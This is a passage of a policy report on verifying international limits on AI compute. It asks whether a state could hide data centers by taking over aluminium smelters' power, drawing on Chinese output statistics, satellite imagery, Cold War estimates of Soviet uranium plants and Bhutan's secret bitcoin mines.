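By 2017 companies had built or begun building many smelters without proper approval, and the government ordered them to stop. Outsiders learned of this quickly because the campaign was public. Gulf Times' *All eyes on China's aluminium sector but little clarity*, a column from that summer by Andy Home of Reuters, says that analysts had already tracked about 2 million tonnes of closures and expected another 4 million. The full total came from a vice-chairman of the national metals association, whom Reuters cites as saying that by the end of the year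 the authorities had halted 5.37 million tonnes of "illegal" capacity and 6.19 million of "non-compliant" capacity.

The halted capacity came to 11.56 million tonnes, about a third of the country's output at the time. Production kept rising during the closures and reached a record in June, so some of that capacity must have been idle or unfinished. China Hongqiao, for instance, had to stop building an expansion of more than a million tonnes.

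The campaign also raised doubts about the official figures. The metals association reported output of 97,700 tonnes a day in June 2017, while the consultancy AZ China independently estimated 104,000. The 6% difference equals 2.3 million tonnes a year. AZ China also found a shortfall in April and May, and Home estimates from all three months that the annual gap is about 3 million tonnes. He suggests that the official count may have dropped the illegal smelters whether or not they had closed.

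If he was right, aluminium plants missing from the statistics were using 3.5 to 4.6 GW, and an analyst looking for unexplained electricity use would have found that much even though none of it was going to a data center.

Even larger anomalies had appeared the year before. Bose, a columnist for the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, noted that annualised official output fell by 6.6 million tonnes between December 2015 and February 2016, then rose by 5.2 million in March and April. He thought this impossible, because a line of 300 cells takes about six months to restart. Gulf Times' *Global aluminium production declines* reports that a common explanation for such jumps is that some smelters report late around the winter holidays. The association and the International Aluminium Institute added a line for "unreported" output to allow for plants they had missed.

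### Power cuts in Yunnan, 2021–2023

Smelters in Yunnan, a mountainous province in the south-west, rely on hydropower. The authorities rationed electricity in Yunnan and elsewhere in 2021, and ordered cuts in Yunnan again in September 2022 and in late October 2023, when the dry season began.

The rationing of 2021 showed up in the national figures within weeks. China made 3.08 million tonnes of aluminium in September, 2.1% less than a year before, according to data from 18 October reported by S&P Global (2021). That drop of 66,000 tonnes is equivalent to about 0.8 million tonnes a year, or the output of three example smelters. S&P Global also counted a fifth monthly fall in a row, but output fell from August to September only because September is a day shorter. Output per day rose slightly.

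In late December the state-owned research agency Antaike put the year's output at 38.9 million tonnes, down from its earlier forecast of 40 million (S&P Global (2021)). Analysts could attribute at most that 1.1 million tonne difference to the rationing, because a forecast can be wrong for many other reasons.

The cuts of 2023 were much harder to see. Liu and Patton, in *China Oct aluminium production at record monthly high*, report that China made a monthly record of 3.62 million tonnes in October, even though smelters in Yunnan had started to reduce output. Daily production fell by 2.1% from September, equivalent to about 0.9 million tonnes a year. The order to cut covered only the last days of October, and smelters in Sichuan and Inner Mongolia were increasing production at the same time. An analyst with only the national total could not have separated these effects. Outsiders knew about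 the cuts because people in the industry told reporters.

In May 2026 the trade data company SMM revised its independent estimates of China's monthly output from 2023 to January 2026, using company disclosures and what it had heard in the market (SMM's *Revision of Domestic Primary Aluminum Output Data* (2026)). It did not state how large the changes were. Anyone who had compared SMM's earlier figures with the official ones to judge the size of the 2023 cuts was therefore using numbers that SMM has since replaced.

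Ordered power cuts could also help inspectors. When a province tells all its smelters to reduce power, a supposed smelter would be worth inspecting if its load stayed steady, or if its load fell with no change in the alumina coming in or the metal going out.

### Smelters that move between provinces

The swap rule lets a company close a smelter in one province and build its replacement in another. The authorities publish these plans in advance. In October 2023, for example, an industry bureau in Xinjiang announced the swap for a local producer's new plant and cited the national rules behind it, according to SMM (2023).

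Argus' *China's Wanji to build aluminium capacity replacement* (2025) describes a larger move, Wanji's plan to replace its 580,000-tonne smelter at Luoyang in central China with a new one in Xinjiang. A local government in Xinjiang made the plan public in August 2025, seven months before construction was due to start and 28 months before the planned first production in December 2027.

The old plant uses around 890 MW, enough to run about 570,000 H100s after allowing for cooling. Once it closes, that power can go to another user, with lines already in place. The swap notice does not have to name that user, but inspectors with a list of swaps would know where and roughly when large power supplies become available, and could ask who took over each one.

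The biggest move is Weiqiao's. Wood Mackenzie reports that the group chose Yunnan for a 2-million-tonne project, and that Binzhou would burn about 9 million tonnes less coal a year once all of that capacity had moved. These figures are consistent, since 2 million tonnes of aluminium take about 27 TWh to make, and 9 million tonnes of coal would generate that much at around 330 grams per kWh, a normal rate for a coal power station. A complete move would leave the Binzhou stations with about 3.1 GW to spare. This is the nearest real equivalent to the site Patel described, with several gigawatts, one owner and power lines that the public grid did not run.

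Relocations also make capacity harder to count. The producer Chalco put national capacity at 44.83 million tonnes at the end of 2025, according to Metalnomist's *Chalco Aluminium Output Rose in 2025 as Primary Metal Prices Supported Revenue* (2026). SMM's *September Liquid Aluminum Ratio Missed Expectations; Slight Decline Expected in October* (2026) gives 46.29 million for September 2026. The difference equals the capacity of nearly six example smelters. It probably arises partly because an old plant and its replacement can both stand for some months, and compilers may count them differently.

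### The errors are larger than the smelter

Output figures still differ. China's statistics bureau reported 45.02 million tonnes for 2025, while Mysteel's *IAI* (2026) gives the International Aluminium Institute's figure as 44.2 million, about 0.8 million lower. The two figures are not fully independent, because the institute has relied on the Chinese metals association for its data.

The gap between the official and institute figures seems to have widened in 2026. Official output for the first half of the year was 23.19 million tonnes, calculated by subtracting the third quarter from Interfax's nine-month total. AlCircle gives 22.34 million, apparently from the institute's series. *Global Aluminium Production Hits 6.25 Million Tonnes In October* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports the institute's October figure as 3.87 million tonnes, more than 3% above September. The institute's September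 figure was therefore at most 3.76 million, while the statistics bureau reported 3.91 million.

AlCircle seems to have mixed the two series by mistake. It subtracted a first-half figure of 21.85 million tonnes for 2025 from the bureau's full-year figure of 45.02 million, and concluded that output had jumped in the second half. With the institute's full-year total of 44.2 million, second-half output was only about 2% higher than in the first half. The reverse mistake could make output appear to fall, and an inspector could wrongly conclude that a smelter had closed.

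The table compares these gaps with the example smelter.

| Comparison | Gap, million tonnes a year | Example smelters |
|---|---|---|
| Official figures, swings in the winter and spring of 2015–16 | 5.2–6.6 | 21–26 |
| Official figure and AZ China's count, spring 2017 | 2.3–3 | 9–12 |
| Statistics bureau and International Aluminium Institute, 2025 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Statistics bureau and AlCircle, first half of 2026 | 1.7 | 7 |
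| Capacity as given by Chalco (end of 2025) and SMM (September 2026) | 1.5 | 6 |

In every row the gap is at least three times the output of the example smelter. Closing the 1.4-million-tonne Shihezi plant might be noticeable against the 2025 gap, but not against the others. National output is therefore useful only for detecting the closure of several large plants at once. Even then, other explanations, such as rationing or late reports, would have to be unlikely.

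### Could other mills make up the metal?

Patel said China could build ten more mills to replace the missing metal. After any closure, the lost tonnes must be made up by other smelters, imports or scrap, offset by lower use or exports, or hidden by a false report.

Ten new plants together making 3 million tonnes would draw about 4.6 GW, nearly all the power that the closure freed. The capacity limit also leaves existing smelters almost no room to expand, since the spare 0.3% of effective capacity is about 136,000 tonnes, barely half of the example smelter's output. They still raise output each year, and growth at the 2025 rate, about a million tonnes a year, would make up the loss of one such plant in three months. But new plants need swaps, which the authorities announce. The government could exempt a secret project from its own rule, but analysts follow new smelters closely, and one with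 no matching closure would attract attention.

Imports would avoid that problem, and their supply is growing. Reuters reports that Chinese companies, unable to expand at home, are building smelters abroad, chiefly in Indonesia. One of these, Hua Chin, has a capacity of 480,000 tonnes, nearly twice the output of the example smelter. Its metal could replace the output of a closed Chinese plant without a new smelter appearing in China, but Indonesian customs records would show the shipments. Shipments from Russia, which supplied more than 90% of China's primary aluminium imports in June 2026 according to AlCircle, would be harder to check in the exporter's records because Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022.

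Extra scrap use would be even harder to trace. CRU estimates that recycled metal made up 22% of Chinese aluminium use in 2024, compared with 30% worldwide, which suggests China used about 12 million tonnes of it. Another 250,000 tonnes would be a 2% increase, well within a normal year's growth.

An inspection of the plant would expose a false report that a closed smelter was still producing, but the report might go unnoticed in national figures because China has a large surplus of alumina. Metalnomist reports that alumina output rose by 8.3% in 2025 while aluminium output rose by 2.4%, so the surplus probably grew by several million tonnes that year. Unused alumina from one smelter would be a small part of it. Analysts also cannot check reported aluminium output against SMM's published estimates of alumina consumption, because SMM calculates those estimates from aluminium output. When it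 revised its output figure in May 2026, its consumption estimate changed automatically.

Local evidence of a closure would be far better, because most Chinese smelters do not cast their metal into ingots. SMM estimates that 78.2% of output in September 2026 went to processing plants as liquid, and most of these plants are close by. Liquid aluminium cannot be stored for long, so if a smelter stopped, the plants it supplies would run short within a day or so and have to buy ingots and melt them, at extra cost. Dozens of managers and drivers would know, and some would complain to the trade analysts who collect output figures each month.

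### Why close a smelter at all?

China is not short of electricity as California was in 2000. It generated 3,910 TWh in the first five months of 2026, 3.6% more than a year earlier, according to statistics bureau figures in AlCircle. The increase averages about 37 GW. At that pace, China's average generation grows by the example smelter's 414 MW every four days and by Patel's 5 GW in about seven weeks.

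Patel made the same point in the same conversation. He thought China could build a gigawatt data center near the Three Gorges Dam in six months and had no trouble building substations or power plants. He said Bitcoin miners had at one point used an estimated 10 GW in that region. If he is right, China has enough spare power that it would have little reason to close a smelter for its electricity.

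Losing the metal would do little to deter a government from closing a smelter. At the price implied by Mozal's exports, 250,000 tonnes of aluminium a year would sell for about $600 million, while TeraWulf expects the servers for a site of similar power at Hawesville to cost $10 billion. A government prepared to spend that much on servers could also afford to import the aluminium.

Replacing a smelter with a data center could still leave the electrical load at a known site unchanged. At a plant with captive power, coal would continue to arrive and the chimneys would continue to smoke. This would help only against verifiers who rely on power data. The closure would also involve the smelter's workers and all its customers, unlike building a data center on empty land beside a new power station.

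China has also built many data centers that it struggles to fill. The Strategist reports that 633 large ones were operating by 2024 under a national plan to move computing west, and that some in the western provinces run at 20 to 30% of capacity. It attributes the low use to poor fibre connections, a lack of skilled staff and weak local demand, and concludes that cheap power alone has not given China usable computing capacity. These sites already have power, cooling and a reason to receive servers, so inspectors with limited time would probably learn more by checking what is installed in them than by searching smelters.

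### Chips are scarcer than power

Patel believed that chips, rather than power or buildings, limited Chinese AI. In October 2024 he estimated that Nvidia was still legally selling China more than a million chips a year, mostly the H20, a weakened model designed to comply with US export rules. China's own production was under a million. He thought smugglers could add only a little.

The best public count of chips supports him, but with a lot of uncertainty. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million advanced AI chips to a named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it attributes 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown holders. China may have more than 1.12 million, because some smuggled chips could be in the larger group and some of the named owners may be Chinese companies.

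If each of the 1.12 million chips drew as much power as an H100, they would need about 1.7 GW with cooling. That is about 0.15% of China's average electricity use, and less than the Shihezi smelter's 2.2 GW. Weiqiao's move would free enough power at the Binzhou stations to run them all. Even if the true number were four times as high, the chips would need about 7 GW, which China adds in under ten weeks. The supply of chips would therefore limit a state's secret data centers before the supply of power did.

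Less efficient hardware would increase a cluster's power demand. The Strategist reports that in November 2025 China began to subsidise electricity by up to half for data centers that use domestic chips, partly to offset the higher power bills from using them. If those chips needed twice the power for the same work, a cluster equal to 100,000 H100s would draw about 310 MW with cooling, three quarters of the example smelter's load. The extra power use would make the cluster more expensive to run and easier to find.

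Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that controlling new chips would greatly reduce the need to search for hidden sites. If every new chip went to a monitored data center, verifiers would need to look for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. Controlling new chips is feasible when they depend on a few companies, such as TSMC in Taiwan, which makes nearly all advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

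China is the hard case because it makes some of its own chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, and that factories which cannot be monitored should halt production. They leave open how the United States and China would check that the other was enforcing these rules at home. If China's declared factories made more chips than they reported, the chip count would be wrong, and verifiers would have to fall back on finding the sites that used the unreported chips. Watching smelters is worth doing as part of that search.

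### Looking for coolers beside the potlines

Epoch AI uses satellite images to estimate a data center's power from its cooling equipment. Its researchers count the cooling units and their fans, measure the fans' diameter and the floor space each unit takes up, and put the results into a model. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity could be half or double the estimate, depending on how fast the fans turn.

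Even with an error that large, a data center using a whole smelter's 414 MW would appear to exceed the looser cluster cap, which allows 156 MW with cooling included. Its estimated use might fall anywhere from about 207 to 828 MW. Both the cap and the lowest estimate are far above the 10 MW at which analysts can usually recognise a data center. Partial conversions would be harder to judge, because a site using 200 MW could appear to use 100 MW, which is under the cap.

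*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how to recognise data center equipment in satellite images. Cooling towers form tight rectangular groups with wide round fans, visible in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres. The smaller fans of air-cooled chillers are clear only in images sharper than 30 centimetres. Backup generators are thin rectangles in regular rows, without fans. Water-cooled chillers are usually hidden indoors. These patterns come mainly from American sites, and other countries build differently, according to the report, though its examples include an Alibaba data center in northern China.

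Researchers disagree about how much such images can reveal. The FAS report cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The report responds that images can still confirm what companies announce. In its two case studies, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, official timelines did not always match conditions on the ground. Less evidence is needed for a smelter, because any data center there would contradict the declaration.

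Verifiers could also afford to buy images of every Chinese smelter each month. Producing 45 million tonnes a year would take 180 plants if each made 250,000 tonnes, and the real number is probably lower because many are larger. Trade publications and swap notices name most of them. At 5 square kilometres per plant, the images would cover 900 square kilometres. FAS gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so a full round would cost between $13,500 and a few hundred thousand dollars.

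A captive coal power station beside a smelter has cooling towers or, in the dry north-west, large banks of fans, so cooling equipment on the site is not suspicious in itself. An analyst would need older pictures for comparison and would look for new coolers away from the power station, close to new or altered halls. New halls are also common. Tianshan is replacing the cells at Shihezi by building on reserved land at the east side of the working plant, and it announced the first of them in November 2025. The finished buildings should be long potline halls with vents along the roof. Rows of chillers and generators outside them would mean that the company had built something other than potlines.

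## Soviet uranium plants and Bhutan's bitcoin mines: finding a hidden user of electricity

In 1959 the CIA estimated how much electricity a secret Soviet uranium plant was using, and its figure was only about 10% too high. In 2023 journalists located four bitcoin mines that the government of Bhutan had never disclosed. These sites all added to electricity demand in their regions, but a data center that took over a smelter's supply would not, so some of the methods that worked in these two cases would not work on it.

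### Turning megawatts into uranium

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs, while weapon-grade uranium is around 90%. In the 1950s Soviet plants raised the share by gaseous diffusion, which means pumping a uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules with the lighter uranium-235 got through slightly more often. Each barrier raises the share only slightly, so a plant needs thousands of them, with compressors pumping the gas day and night. American diffusion plants eventually needed roughly 500 MWh of electricity per kilogram of weapon-grade uranium. The example smelter uses about as much to make 34 tonnes of aluminium.

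The CIA officer Henry Lowenhaupt explains in *The Decryption of a Picture* that a uranium enrichment plant's output is directly proportional to the power it uses. Analysts who knew a plant's power use could therefore estimate its output, and they had little other evidence. In a February 1954 estimate, the CIA concluded that the first large Soviet plutonium reactor had probably started up in 1948. But in the same estimate it called the evidence on uranium enrichment "meager", according to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*.

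### Subtracting the known users

Economists at the CIA tried to work out the atomic sites' share by subtraction. They estimated how much electricity a region generated and how much its ordinary users consumed, and attributed the rest to the atomic sites. In full, the calculation is:

unexplained electricity = generation + imports − exports − line losses − known users

Errors in every other term carry over into the result. Suppose analysts know that a region generates 5,000 MW, to within 5%, and that its known users take 4,000 MW, to within 10%. Ignoring losses, 1,000 MW is unexplained. The two errors are 250 and 400 MW, and if they are unrelated they combine to about 470 MW, so the true figure could be about 500 or 1,500 MW. An error of one percentage point in the line losses would shift the estimate by another 50 MW.

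Some of the data could also make the method circular. In a declassified CIA list of Soviet power stations, the estimates of new capacity came largely from published plans and the needs of particular local factories. An analyst who subtracted those needs from that capacity would find little left over, whether or not a secret plant was there.

Managers at the agency doubted that subtraction would ever give a reliable figure, and they had similar doubts about the other method, tracing the power lines into each site.

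### Reading a censored photograph

Charles Reeves, an engineer who had controlled the flow of electricity around Boston, worked on the power lines. In August 1958 he showed Lowenhaupt a photograph from *Ogonyok*, a Soviet illustrated magazine, of the control room in Sverdlovsk that ran the Urals power grid. A large board on the wall looked like a diagram of the whole network. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and someone had cropped the picture.

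Reeves wanted to know how much power reached three secret sites: a gaseous diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, a plutonium plant at Kyshtym, and a complex near Nizhnyaya Tura whose purpose nobody in the West knew. The Soviet Union kept information about electricity in the Urals secret, and the only serious studies of the whole grid were two reports written for the German general staff in 1944.

At first he could recognise only one station, a hydroelectric plant near Perm, because a Soviet trade journal had published a diagram of its connections. Soviet publications also reported that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from there to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, so he could identify that substation and follow its other lines across the board. The symbols he took for two power stations had five and eight dots, matching the number of generators British engineers had counted when they visited those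 stations in 1957.

Reeves spent about five months checking the rest against roughly 140 other sources, including 103 references in Soviet newspapers and journals, reports from returned prisoners of war and pictures taken by high-altitude balloons. Two of these checks were decisive:

- A Soviet anniversary book gave the length of a new line "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles (164 kilometres). Reeves measured that distance along the railway from the power station at Nizhnyaya Tura and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk instead.
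- A balloon recovered in Iceland had photographed the same route bypassing the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. The power station at Nizhnyaya Tura therefore existed only to supply the two secret sites in the north.

The second finding made subtraction much easier, because there were almost no ordinary customers to subtract. Reeves concluded that seven 110-kilovolt and three 220-kilovolt lines supplied Verkh Neyvinsk, and he calculated the power flow from the lines and the stations feeding them. He finished in April 1959, eight months after showing Lowenhaupt the photograph. A U-2 spy plane photographed two of the sites that July.

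| Site | Estimate, April 1959 | Error range, as H100s with cooling | What the U-2 flight showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verkh Neyvinsk | 1,000 MW ± 15% | ± 96,000 | Estimate about 10% too high |
| Kyshtym | 150 MW ± 30% | ± 29,000 | Nothing, because of cloud |
| Nizhnyaya Tura | Up to 100 MW | Up to 64,000 | A site for making and storing nuclear weapons |

### How good was the estimate?

If the estimate for Verkh Neyvinsk was 10% too high, the plant drew about 910 MW, well inside the range Reeves had given. However, the corrected figure also came from American analysts, who inferred it from photographs of the substations. Bukharin reports that by 1965 US intelligence judged its own figures for the power going into Soviet diffusion plants to be reasonably accurate. Neither he nor Lowenhaupt cites Soviet records of the plant's consumption.

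An error margin of 150 MW is enough power for about 96,000 H100s, almost as many as the looser of the two proposed cluster caps would allow. That was the smallest margin a specialist could reach after months of work on a single plant with its own power station.

At Nizhnyaya Tura, Reeves could put a limit on the power use but could not tell what the power was for. Bukharin lists the site as an enrichment plant until the late 1950s and a warhead factory afterwards, and says Washington learned what it did only after 1959. Inspectors who found an unexplained 100 MW load today would have the same problem.

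Photographs from above did not always help. *Mission to Birch Woods*, a CIA account of the U-2 flights over Soviet atomic sites, describes hopes that good pictures of an enrichment plant would reveal its use of electricity and cooling water. But the CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, which used aerial and satellite photographs, reports that cloud completely covered the area between Nizhnyaya Tura and Verkh Neyvinsk in the satellite pictures. Reeves had worked out this stretch with a map and a railway line.

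### The switch to centrifuges

The estimates of output were much less certain than the estimates of power. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), an archive's summary of a declassified US estimate, gives a total of 76,000 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium by mid-1961 and a forecast of 285,000 by mid-1966, an increase of about 42,000 kilograms a year. At 500 MWh per kilogram, that would take an average of 2.4 GW, more than twice what Verkh Neyvinsk used. But if Soviet plants needed 50% more electricity per kilogram, the same 2.4 GW would produce a third less uranium. Bukharin says analysts in 1965 were still very uncertain about the plants' efficiency.

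They also missed that the Soviet Union had begun using gas centrifuges. These spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall, and they need a small fraction of the electricity that diffusion does. According to Bukharin, a pilot centrifuge plant began operating at Verkh Neyvinsk in 1957, the year before Reeves saw the photograph. The first part of a full industrial plant was running there by 1962, and the whole plant by 1964. In a July 1964 estimate, US intelligence still judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union was producing significant amounts of uranium-235 with centrifuges.

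Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, says in *From Centrifuges to Batteries and 3D Printers* that officials decided in 1958 to switch from diffusion to centrifuges, and it dates the first commercial centrifuges to 1964. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, also gives 1964 as the start and says the switch took until the early 1990s. Both technologies were therefore in use for decades, and an analyst who knew a site's total power but assumed it used only diffusion would have underestimated its output.

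The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation Risk* describes declassified American studies that began in late 1959, the year Reeves finished his estimate. One declassified study, published by the National Security Archive (2022), concluded that a small secret centrifuge plant, able to supply a few weapons, would need only about 3 MW. A load that small could not be found by subtracting known uses from a region's electricity supply.

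Computing has not reached that point, because 10,000 H100s still need about 16 MW with cooling. But if computing per watt keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, the same computing capacity will need only 3 MW in about three and a half years.

### Bhutan's secret mines

Bhutan's mines came to light through the bankruptcies of BlockFi and Celsius, two American firms that took in cryptocurrency and lent it out. Both collapsed in 2022, and their court papers listed Druk Holding and Investments (DHI), the kingdom's state investment fund, as a customer. In February 2023 BlockFi accused DHI of defaulting on a $30 million loan, according to CoinMarketCap. IR Insider's *Secret Bhutanese Crypto Mining Facilities Location Unveiled* calls the bankruptcies the first sign that the government was investing in cryptocurrency.

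Druk Holding and Investments confirmed in May 2023 that it was involved in bitcoin, but gave no details, according to FullyCrypto. It has also announced a partnership with the mining company Bitdeer to open a cryptocurrency data center. The existing mines remained secret until late November 2023, when *Forbes* published the locations of four. One was on the site of Education City, a failed development project, and the others were at Dochula Pass, in the town of Trongsa and in the Dagana district.

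That was about nine months after BlockFi's complaint. If mining began in 2019, as Blockworks reports, the government had kept the mines secret for about four years by then. The starting date is uncertain. Sumability's *Bhutan Secretly Built Large Bitcoin Mines Using Hydropower* says the fund began in 2019 to make up for pandemic losses, which had not yet happened. FullyCrypto gives 2020. Blockworks says satellite images show the mines expanding in 2020, so the fund may have started with a small trial the year before.

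The bitcoin network's public records give a later date, February 2021. They identify users only by strings of characters, but analysts had linked some of these to DHI and found that it first received bitcoin that month, from a mining pool, according to Blockworks' *The Kingdom of Bhutan is onchain and mining millions in BTC*.

Trade and electricity figures supported the story. Sumability reports that Bhutan imported more than $220 million of mining equipment from China and that industrial electricity use rose 63% in 2022. Mining had turned the country into a net importer of electricity, according to ForkLog's *Forbes reveals the locations of Bhutan’s bitcoin farms*. Bhutan is small enough for one new industry to change the national totals, but a large new factory could have caused the same rise, so the electricity figures alone would not have shown that the new user was mining bitcoin.

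The Kashmir Monitor's *Bhutan Runs Secret State-Owned Bitcoin Mining Facilities in Remote Mountainous Region* reports that satellite images showed long rectangular units, cooling systems, high-capacity power lines and transformers. Some of the images came from Satellite Vu, which specialises in thermal images. *Forbes* also had sources who knew about Bhutan's cryptocurrency investments and may have told its reporters where to look. The case is therefore weaker evidence than the headlines suggest that satellites can find hidden sites by searching a whole country.

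### How much power did the mines use?

Public figures allow only a rough estimate of the mines' power draw. Recent mining machines each drew about 3.3 kW and sold for roughly $3,000 to $10,000 in 2021 and 2022, depending on the bitcoin price. At those prices, $220 million would buy 22,000 to 73,000 machines, which would draw about 73 to 242 MW in total. FullyCrypto's figure of tens of thousands of machines is consistent with this estimate.

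Bhutan's bitcoin output suggests a higher figure. Blockworks reports that the country mined 27,727 bitcoins in about three and a half years, around 2.5% of the roughly 1.1 million that all miners earned in that time. If the whole network drew about 12 GW on average, Bhutan's share would be around 300 MW. Blockworks's count may include coins that the fund moved between its own accounts, or coins from machines that a partner imported separately.

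An estimate of 100 to 300 MW is about as precise as these sources allow. That much power would run 64,000 to 192,000 H100s with cooling, and even 64,000 is well above the lower cluster cap of 10,000. Analysts could not make the second estimate for an AI cluster, because a cluster leaves no such public record.

### A cluster in a smelter's place

The methods used in these two cases would perform very differently if a data center replaced a smelter of equal size and the government kept reporting the smelter as open.

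| Evidence | What it revealed | If a cluster replaced a smelter |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction of known users | Part of the CIA's work on atomic sites | No unexplained electricity |
| Tracing lines to a site | About 1,000 MW at Verkh Neyvinsk | Right megawatts, wrong user |
| Growth in industrial demand | A 63% jump in Bhutan in 2022 | No growth |
| Foreign court and loan records | The first clue in Bhutan | Useful if foreign lenders or suppliers take part |
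| Imports of machines | $220 million of mining equipment | Useful for imported chips only |
| Satellite images | Four mines in Bhutan | Useful, and easier because smelters are known sites |

Reeves's map included an aluminium smelter at Kamensk, south-east of Sverdlovsk. A large power station there mainly supplied the smelter, and he had no reason to question this. If the Soviet government had shut the potlines and given the power to a secret user, the board in the photograph would have looked the same. Only evidence about the smelter's production, such as a material balance of its alumina and metal, could have revealed the change.

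Partial conversions would be even harder to detect. An error of 15% in estimating the example smelter's 414 MW is 62 MW, enough to power about 40,000 H100s, so even an analyst as successful as Reeves could not have told whether a cluster of that size was using part of the supply.

The subtraction method works much better when a smelter has closed openly, because analysts then remove it from the list of known users and any power still flowing to the site is unexplained. If the lines to Mozal had kept carrying 950 MW after March 2026, for instance, all of it would have stood out. Keeping the list of users up to date matters more to the method than measuring electricity precisely.

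Satellite images do not depend on that list, but an analyst who looks only for cooling towers or fans could miss a site cooled with lake or river water. In a 1945 letter quoted by Bukharin, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic project, argued for putting the first plutonium complex beside a lake because steam from cooling towers would give it away. Verifiers should therefore also check thermal images of lakes and rivers near a suspect smelter for unusually warm water.

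### What inspections add

Reeves needed a spy plane to confirm his estimate, and even then the CIA could not see inside the buildings. Nuclear inspectors can sometimes go in. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, learned to deal with secret sites.

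The IAEA's original agreements covered only the sites that a state declared, and Iraq nearly built nuclear weapons at secret sites in the early 1990s. The IAEA then drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit nearly any location in a country and take samples to test for traces of nuclear material. They give the state 24 hours' notice for many nuclear-related sites. Many states have not signed an Additional Protocol.

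According to Baker, inspectors rely mainly on tips that national intelligence agencies choose to share to know where to go. Other countries would not find an accusation based only on such a tip credible, but a visit can confirm it or clear the accused state. Baker and colleagues note that intelligence about AI has the same weakness, because other parties would find it hard to verify.

Power accounting would work well in this system as a source of tips. Its false alarms would matter less, because inspectors could settle them on site. At the Tiwai Point smelter, the mismatch between electricity use and metal output was equivalent to 46 MW, probably for innocent reasons. An inspector inside such a plant could count the working cells, read the meter and see whether any of the supply went elsewhere. The owner of a 414 MW data center could not empty it overnight, because its 265,000 H100s would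 fill about 33,000 servers.

IAEA inspectors can detect radiation from uranium and plutonium and pick up particles of them with a cloth, but chips leave no similar traces. If the machines had been removed, AI inspectors would have to look for the cables, cooling pipes and electrical equipment that had served them.

Mandatory declarations help even when a state lies, because it has to invent details that inspectors can check against other records. Baker gives the example of Syria, which very probably tried to build a secret reactor. Syria said it had bought large quantities of barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. A state that claimed a closed smelter was still running would have to report electricity, alumina, carbon and metal figures that agreed with each other and with its suppliers' records.

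Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest version of the nuclear system, but it has faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and an undetected one would not appear in the record. The system also depends on states agreeing to it. The Soviet Union refused inspections in the first missile agreements of the 1970s because it feared espionage, so verification had to rely on satellites.

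The IAEA sets the interval between its regular visits by how quickly a state could turn diverted material into a weapon, usually one, three or twelve months. The same rule would be hard to meet for AI training. A cluster using the example smelter's power would need three to four months to pass a limit of 10^27 FLOP, so a visit every three months could come in time. But it would pass a limit of 10^25 FLOP in about 26 hours, so inspectors could not expect to stop the training run and would have to prove the violation afterwards from the machines still on the site.
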